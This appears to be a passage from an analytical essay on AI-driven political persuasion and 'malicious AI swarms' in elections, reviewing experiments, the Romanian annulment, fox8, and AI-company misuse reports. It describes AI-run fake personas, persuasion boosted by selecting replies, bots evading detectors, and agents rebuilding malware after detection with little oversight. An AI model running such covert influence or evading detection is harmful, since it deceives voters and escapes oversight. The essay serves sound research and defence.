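GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word text, a gain of 52%, so the text alone must have moved people by about 7 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or personally tailored messages over a generic one. The GPT-4.5 experiment was larger and better able to detect differences of a few points, so its result on conversation is probably more reliable.

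Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to adapt each message to a community's beliefs and slang. In the British experiments, giving the model information about the person it was talking to increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, which suggests that such tailoring would add little persuasive power. It might still help an account gain acceptance in a community, which the experiments did not test.

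In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments around the US, Canadian and Polish national elections and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. In the US experiment, more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes of conversation, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. In Canada and Poland the movement was about 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

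Two sets of experiments from 2026 compared AI with people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. The share in favour of letting illegal immigrants qualify for lower tuition fees rose by 20.3 percentage points among people who talked to a chatbot, compared with 13.5 points among those who watched a human campaign video. The comparison favours the chatbot a little, because the video lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical chatbot conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the AI.

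Hackenburg and colleagues gave human persuaders a better chance in their 2026 experiments. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children, so it can influence people's actions as well as their opinions.

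| Experiment | People persuaded | Immediate effect | Comparison or later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | 9.4 points on a 0–100 scale | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect left after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, US part | More than 2,000 | 3.9 points towards Harris among likely Trump voters | About a third left after more than a month, across the elections |
| Chen and colleagues, tuition question | Part of a sample of 12,988 | 20.3 points in the share in favour | 13.5 points for a campaign video |
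| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923 across four experiments | 4.6 points more than elite debaters | A tie with coached debaters when the AI wrote as briefly and slowly as they did |

The rows are on different scales, so 20.3 points in one is not twice the effect of 9.4 in another. Chen and colleagues counted the people who ended up on one side of a question, and even a small change in opinion can move someone from one side to the other.

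### How accurate were the arguments?

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the chatbots' factual claims as accurate, but the most persuasive methods produced more errors. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use plenty of facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that an AI set up to be as persuasive as possible would move people by 15.9 points and get about 30% of its claims wrong.

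The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Making many claims increased persuasion whether or not all of them were true. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the chatbots in the *Nature* project also got some facts wrong, especially when supporting right-wing positions.

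An operator would not need one of the largest models. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9 by training a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### From a paid conversation to a passing view

Participants in the 2025 British experiments could have stopped after two turns and still been paid, but they continued for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. People evidently don't mind discussing politics with an AI once they have started. But the participants had signed up for a survey, and Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether many people would hold such demanding conversations outside one. In the *Nature* experiments, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to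 Nature Asia.

The 7-point effect of a 200-word message can't be applied to every view of a post, because it was measured on people who were shown the whole text. A view in a feed may last a second or two, and the viewer can skip the post, disbelieve it or forget it by the evening. Viewers also hear competing arguments from campaigns and friends, while an experiment usually measures the effect of one side's argument before anyone has answered it.

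A covert AI account also has to write at roughly human length and speed to pass as an ordinary user. In the 2026 experiments, the AI wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A covert account under such limits would be about as persuasive as a very good human debater, which is still impressive for something that costs so little, but only if people stopped to talk to it.

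More influence operations may use AI to converse with people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already do this by text, and note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. The experiments are a better guide to those conversations than to deepfakes on TikTok, though a covert operator does not normally control the chatbot people choose to consult.

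### How many votes could one fake move?

A rough upper limit needs only three numbers:

*votes changed* = *V* × *s* × *d*

Here *V* is the number of people who saw the fake, *s* is the share of them who were eligible to vote in that election, and *d* is the share of those voters who changed their vote because of it. Counting every view as a different person gives the largest possible *V*. A voter who switches from one leading candidate to the other changes the gap between them by two votes, while one who stays home changes it by one.

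The fake news bulletins about Catherine Connolly had 160,000 views by the higher count, and Connolly won by about 490,000 votes. If each view had come from a different Connolly voter, and all of them had switched to Heather Humphreys, the gap would have shrunk by 320,000 votes and Connolly would still have won by about 170,000. This calculation doesn't depend on how persuasive the videos were, but it leaves out copies on other platforms and in private messages.

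More realistic assumptions give a far smaller effect. Suppose 70% of the viewers, or 112,000 people, could vote. Eady and colleagues cite earlier research in which Facebook advertisements or campaign videos changed vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points. If the fake led 0.7% of the 112,000 to switch, that would be 784 votes, which would change the gap by 1,568.

The same fake could matter more in a close race. Trump won Wisconsin in 2016 by about 22,700 votes, so roughly 11,400 Trump voters switching to Clinton would have reversed the result there.

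| Assumption | Votes changed | Change in the gap | Share of Connolly's lead | Share of Trump's Wisconsin lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% eligible, 0.7% switch | 784 | 1,568 | 0.3% | 7% |
| 70% eligible, 5% switch | 5,600 | 11,200 | 2% | 49% |
| Everyone eligible, everyone switches | 160,000 | 320,000 | 65% | 14 times the lead |

At the 0.7% rate, a fake would have had to reach about 1.6 million eligible voters to reverse the result in Wisconsin, where about 3 million people voted. Even at the invented 5% rate, 160,000 views would not have been enough. But George W. Bush won Florida by only 537 votes in 2000, and at the 0.7% rate, a fake that reached about 38,000 eligible voters there could have reversed the result.

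The calculation depends heavily on the assumed effect. The effect of an ordinary advertisement may not predict that of a shocking accusation made two days before a vote, and people who share a fake can spread it to others who aren't included in the view count. But many viewers of a viral video live in another state or country, or have already voted. Fakes are also most likely to reach people who already dislike the target and wouldn't have voted for them anyway.

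### Distrust and changes of subject

An operation can do harm without changing votes. Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's 2016 campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Talk of Russian interference made many people doubt that Trump had won legitimately. That doubt may have made Americans more willing to believe false claims of fraud in 2020, though the study did not test this. If so, exaggerating an operation's success can help the people who ran it.

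Fake text can also make people suspicious of real text. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, when people mistook more of a model's output for human writing, they also mistook more human writing for AI. Part of this is an artefact, because participants probably guessed that about half the items came from each source and balanced their answers to match. Schroeder and colleagues expect similar suspicion on social media, where people could dismiss a genuine opponent as a bot.

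Operations can also change what people talk about, as Storm-1516 did with the stories about Zelensky that Jackson and Hendrix discuss. People who debunk a false story about a Bugatti are spending time on a subject Russia chose, even though their opinions have not changed.

### Romania's annulled election

The most serious consequence of a suspected online operation so far was the cancellation of Romania's 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had placed well behind the leaders, won the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, citing undeclared campaign funding and the opaque use of digital technologies and AI.

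Most of the public evidence came from intelligence reports that President Klaus Iohannis declassified on 4 December. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that promoted Georgescu, many of which became active in the two weeks before the vote. They also said that one TikTok user had paid about $381,000 to others who promoted Georgescu. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending.

This is fairly good evidence of coordination and hidden money, but weaker evidence of who was responsible. The published reports compared the campaign with Russian operations elsewhere but included no proof that Russia had run it. Later in December, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The role of AI also remained unclear. The ruling mentioned it, but the published reports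 were mostly about accounts and paid influencers.

The reports also did not estimate how many votes the campaign had changed. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, Marcel Ciolacu, and only the top two reached the runoff. The TikTok campaign would have had to win Georgescu at least 175,000 of his roughly 2.1 million votes to put him in the runoff, assuming all of those votes would otherwise have gone to Ciolacu. A campaign of this size could have done that, but the number of accounts cannot prove that it did.

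The gap between second and third place was much smaller, at about 2,700 votes. At the 0.7% rate used above, a campaign that reached about 200,000 voters could have decided which candidate joined Georgescu in the runoff.

Romania held the election again in May 2025, after the authorities barred Georgescu from running. George Simion, a nationalist who had backed Georgescu, won about 41% in the first round before losing the runoff to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest. Some of Simion's voters may have been angry about the annulment, but a vote that large suggests that much of Georgescu's support had been real.

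## Has a malicious AI swarm been seen in an election?

Nobody has publicly documented an election operation that meets all five of the *Science* article's criteria for a malicious AI swarm. Researchers have found networks of accounts that posted text written by a language model, including one that took sides in American races in 2024. The accounts in these networks worked together, and some ran with little supervision, but there is no evidence that they learned from people's reactions.

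The *Science* article's two lead authors, Schroeder and Kunst, reached a similar conclusion nine months later. Their October 2026 paper with other researchers, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, finds "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. This does not rule out a small swarm, or one that people partly supervise.

### From AI-written posts to swarms

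The October paper sorts operations that use AI into four levels:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | Writes, translates or varies messages | Run the campaign |
| Coordinated synthetic personas | Helps many accounts keep different identities while serving one campaign | Direct most of the activity |
| Adaptive multi-agent campaign | Responds to engagement, changes messages or targets and coordinates the accounts | Supervise less |
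| Goal-revising swarm | Also changes its intermediate aims and reassigns tasks | Supervise least |

An operation can count as a swarm at the third level or above, because the paper does not require agents to revise their goals. The paper treats the fourth level as speculative. Fake accounts that repost central messages on a fixed schedule are not a swarm. Deepfakes, which make up most of the evidence from the 2024 elections, belong on the first level.

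Schroeder and colleagues expect operations that combine people and AI to come before autonomous swarms. People can supply local knowledge, established accounts and credibility, while AI supplies volume and variety. Such an operation could do much of what the researchers fear without meeting their criterion of minimal human oversight.

### The fox8 botnet

The best-studied early case, a botnet of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT, had nothing to do with an election. Yang and Menczer described it in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023). Filippo Menczer later co-wrote the *Science* article.

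The researchers searched for the phrase "as an AI language model", which ChatGPT often used when refusing a request. They found 9,112 accounts that had posted it between October 2022 and April 2023. In a sample of 100, about three-quarters probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. Many of the others linked to the same three websites, including fox8.news, so the researchers picked out every account in the search results that linked to those sites. This method missed any accounts in the network that had never posted the phrase, so the count of 1,140 accounts is a minimum.

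The accounts used stolen selfies, followed one another and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They mixed original posts with replies and reposts, and sometimes chatted among themselves. Yang and Menczer suspected that one fixed set of probabilities determined what each account did and how often, while ChatGPT only wrote the text. The network was therefore coordinated but did not adapt.

The 2023 study found that the bots had an average of only 74 followers each, about 14 of them other bots in the network, and it did not measure how the platform's recommendation algorithm responded to them. But in a 2026 article on the South African technology site Stuff, Menczer wrote that the bots had "accumulated significant numbers of followers and influence" by tricking the algorithm.

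The study's detection results are more worrying. Botometer, a bot detector from Menczer's own university, rated nearly all the accounts as human. A method based on OpenAI's text detector did better in a controlled test, but labelled 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts as bots. When the researchers examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts, only a few looked suspicious.

### AI accounts in the 2024 US election

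The closest known case in an election is a network of at least 686 X accounts that posted more than 130,000 times in 2024. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) reports that the network used language models to reply to real people's posts about the presidential race, five Senate races and one House race. It supported Donald Trump and mostly attacked Democrats, but it also backed a candidate in each of two Republican primaries, and both lost. Many of its other replies were about sport, probably to make the accounts look normal.

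The network's replies fitted the posts above them, so it responded to its surroundings, but its accounts stayed silent when somebody answered them. Instructions that leaked into the posts showed that the operator had asked for a right-wing perspective. People had also put some care into the profiles, for example by matching banner images to profile pictures.

By mid-September the posts had received 5,584 likes and reposts, about one for every 23 posts. A typical post had several dozen views. At 30 views each, the posts would have about 4 million views in total, but that figure includes the replies about sport and counts some people many times. Linvill and Warren did not identify the operator. They doubted it was a foreign state or a lone enthusiast, and thought a domestic campaign was possible or even likely.

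DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) describes another network on X, whose accounts used the outdated hashtag Trump2020 and sometimes argued with themselves. One account contradicted Elon Musk's false claims of election fraud. Apparently nobody was checking the posts, so this network may well have met the criterion of little human oversight, but the lack of oversight made the operation worse.

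Similar networks were still active in 2026. In February, Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026) reported in *A New Brood* that X accounts had posed as Australians, Americans and Filipinos and posted AI-generated comments on each country's politics. They judged that the network very likely came from China. They called the accounts "AI-assisted", which fits the Science paper's second level better than its third.

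### The 200,000 accounts on X

On 27 August 2026 X said it had found about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm. Only 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, according to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*. Those posts blamed data centres for high electricity prices, which is a political subject but not an election campaign. X said it suspends accounts that break its authenticity rules, but Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported that it was unclear what X would do about this network.

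Darren Linvill then searched a Clemson archive of suspended accounts for a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. X had probably suspended them before they could gain a following, and Linvill called the episode a "non-story" (TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*).

OpenAI had already exposed the people behind some of these posts. Its *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes them as probably a social media team at a private Chinese company that worked for provincial governments. They asked ChatGPT in Chinese for English comments and cartoons. They also wanted lasting, believable personas and code to manage interactions on several platforms. These plans overlap with the definition of a swarm, but people were still requesting the posts.

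X has not explained what the other 199,800 accounts did. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, asks whether the 200 belonged to a dedicated campaign or whether data centres were just one theme of a much larger spam operation. Without an answer, we know that X found 200,000 suspected fake accounts, but not how many AI agents there were, if any.

### Cases in which AI helped to run accounts

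In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 political accounts for its clients. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025), Claude made tactical decisions about how the accounts should engage with others, and the operators used the service to reach tens of thousands of real accounts. Anthropic's report is stronger evidence of AI control than a leaked prompt, because the company could see the operators' instructions to its model. It had not confirmed a link to any state.

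A later operation directly targeted elections. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, which Anthropic traced to a technology company in Istanbul. The operators used Claude to build and run the platform, which had about 1,000 fake X accounts, a fabricated news outlet called Malaysia Pulse, and profiles of voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The platform made accounts look normal for a while before using them, and tracked the likes and views they generated.

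People still set the targets, and one request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Artificial views raise the view count but don't persuade anyone. Anthropic found no evidence that the operation had spread into real communities, and could not verify the view counts on the operators' dashboards.

Anthropic also found that operators increasingly keep their instructions in memory files, which they reuse across hundreds of sessions. These files help a campaign stay consistent, but they don't show that each persona remembers its earlier conversations, which the *Science* definition requires.

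*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes a test run in late 2025 by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. The researchers set up a system that wrote posts, made pictures and videos for them, and published everything through fake accounts on seven platforms. Nobody had to intervene after the initial set-up. The researchers kept the content non-political, and estimated that €10 could pay for thousands of images or hundreds of videos. The system only created and published content, and the researchers did not test whether several agents could coordinate or learn from an audience.

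### The five criteria applied

| Operation | Lasting identity and memory | Coordination | Real-time adaptation | Little human oversight | Several platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox8, 2023 | Identities, but no sign of memory | Yes | No sign | Probably | Known only on Twitter |
| Network found by Linvill and Warren, 2024 | Identities, but no sign of memory | Yes | Replies fitted each post, but no sign of learning | Partly | Known only on X |
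| Commercial service using Claude, 2025 | Identities, memory unclear | Yes | Partly, since Claude chose how to engage | Partly | Yes, Facebook and X |
| Malaysian platform, 2026 | Identities, memory unclear | Yes | Tracked engagement, but no sign of agents learning from it | No, people set the targets | Yes |
| Data-centre accounts on X, 2026 | Planned, but accounts were short-lived | Yes | No sign | No, people ordered the posts | Yes |
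| NATO centre's test, 2025 | A persona with a consistent face | Not tested | No | Yes | Yes, seven |

Coordination is the easiest criterion to meet, and older botnets met it too. The evidence is weakest for adaptation, although adaptation is much of what would make a swarm more dangerous than a botnet. The accounts in Taiwan that Vanderbilt's researchers called AI-powered are not in the table because the public evidence doesn't show how much the software controlled them.

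### Why has nobody confirmed one?

Perhaps nobody uses swarms in elections yet. In that case, investigators who can see inside an operation should keep finding people in charge, as OpenAI did with the data-centre posts and Anthropic did in Malaysia. But AI companies see only what happens on their own models. The network that Linvill and Warren studied switched from OpenAI's model to a less restricted one in June 2024, five months before the election.

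If nobody has used a malicious swarm in an election, a lack of technology is a poor explanation. In the same 2026 report, Anthropic describes suspected Russian spies whose AI agents checked whether security software had detected their malware and, if so, rebuilt it without being told to. Those agents adapted to feedback with little oversight, as a swarm would. Hacking may be easier to automate than persuasion, because an agent can check whether malware was caught, while a like is weak evidence of whether somebody will change their vote.

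Another possibility is that swarms are active and nobody has noticed. If so, discoveries would depend on accidents, and better tools or data would reveal capable operations that had been running for some time. Accidents did expose fox8 and both of the 2024 US networks. Platforms also fail to remove many cruder fake accounts. Five weeks after Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought fake engagement, X had removed 82% of the accounts that delivered it, but Instagram had removed only 22% and TikTok 4%.

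So far, however, the accidents have revealed simple systems. This is only weak evidence against hidden swarms, because careless operators probably also have the simplest software. The theory that swarms are operating undetected is also hard to disprove, since finding no swarms at all would fit it too.

Simpler methods may also be good enough. If so, operators with plenty of money and skill will probably keep using influencers, staged videos and paid engagement even when they could use agents. Storm-1516, for example, usually spread its stories about Zelensky through influencers, according to the interview by Jackson and Hendrix. Clemson's Media Forensics Hub also studied the group's activity around Hungary's 2026 parliamentary election.

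OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found that other operators typically use AI together with older tools, including websites and social media accounts. In Anthropic's cases, the content that reached the most real people went out through state media, including radio and global television, and operators who already have such outlets have less need for large numbers of fake accounts.

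This explanation currently has the best support because it accounts for what known operators do without assuming hidden ones. But it may not stay true. Menczer describes a simulation in which fake accounts influenced a community most effectively by infiltrating it first. Most of these networks failed because they couldn't win real followers. If agents could do that as easily as they now write posts, operators would have a good reason to switch to them.

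### How lost data weakens the test

Outside researchers could once check a platform's claims in much more detail. In October 2022, the day before Musk bought Twitter, the company gave researchers posts from six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the US midterms. DiResta's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory and its partners found that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets (84%) had received no likes. For the 200,000 accounts in 2026, X published a few examples and no engagement figures. The Stanford group, which had published more than 70 analyses of such operations, no longer exists.

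Yang and Menczer warned in 2023 that the end of free access to Twitter's data might make their study impossible to repeat. Patrick Warren told Dean Jackson that researchers can still count posts containing particular words, as the Clemson team did with the Zelensky stories. This method works badly for a swarm because its agents would all use different words. Researchers would instead need to know which account posted what and when.

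*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* proposes tests that depend on such histories. Researchers could examine how a persona reacts when somebody corrects it, or whether the remaining accounts take on new tasks after a platform removes others. They would also have to check for human editing, which could make a supervised campaign look like an adaptive one. Platforms hold most of the records needed for these tests.

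When researchers have less data, the absence of confirmed cases is weaker evidence that no swarm was active. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a swarm was active in an election. If researchers would have detected an active swarm 80% of the time, finding nothing should lower that estimate to 17%. If they would have detected it 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 44%. Nobody knows the real detection rate, but losing access to data has almost certainly lowered it.

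### The step from deepfakes to swarms

The *Science* article moves quickly from the deepfakes of 2024 to a warning about swarms. Nobody seems to have published a critique of this step, but an obvious objection is that a deepfake is a piece of content, while a swarm is a way of running accounts. Even a thousand deepfakes would not be evidence of a swarm if unconnected people posted them, and a swarm might never post one. Sceptics such as Simon and Altay also make a general argument that applies here, that producing more material does not create an audience for it.

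Schroeder and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. Early in the article, they write that they "distinguish documented trends from projections" and indicate where uncertainty remains. The sentence after the 2024 examples is a projection, because it describes what swarms "can" do without guardrails. On this reading, the deepfakes show only that people already use AI to interfere in elections, and the argument about swarms depends on separate research into what agents can do.

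The article does not always distinguish between the two. Its opening paragraph calls swarms an emerging threat, but then says in the present tense that they "threaten democracy". It also says that the leap from human-driven to AI-driven influence operations "is underway", without saying how far it has gone. A reader could easily conclude that someone had already observed a swarm in operation.

Menczer went further in the article on Stuff, writing that the threat was "no longer theoretical" because evidence suggested that "these tactics are already being deployed". The only real network the article describes is fox8, which seems to have followed fixed rules. The claim is correct and compatible with the October paper if "these tactics" means AI-written personas that boost one another, but fox8 does not support it if the phrase means agents that adapt on their own.
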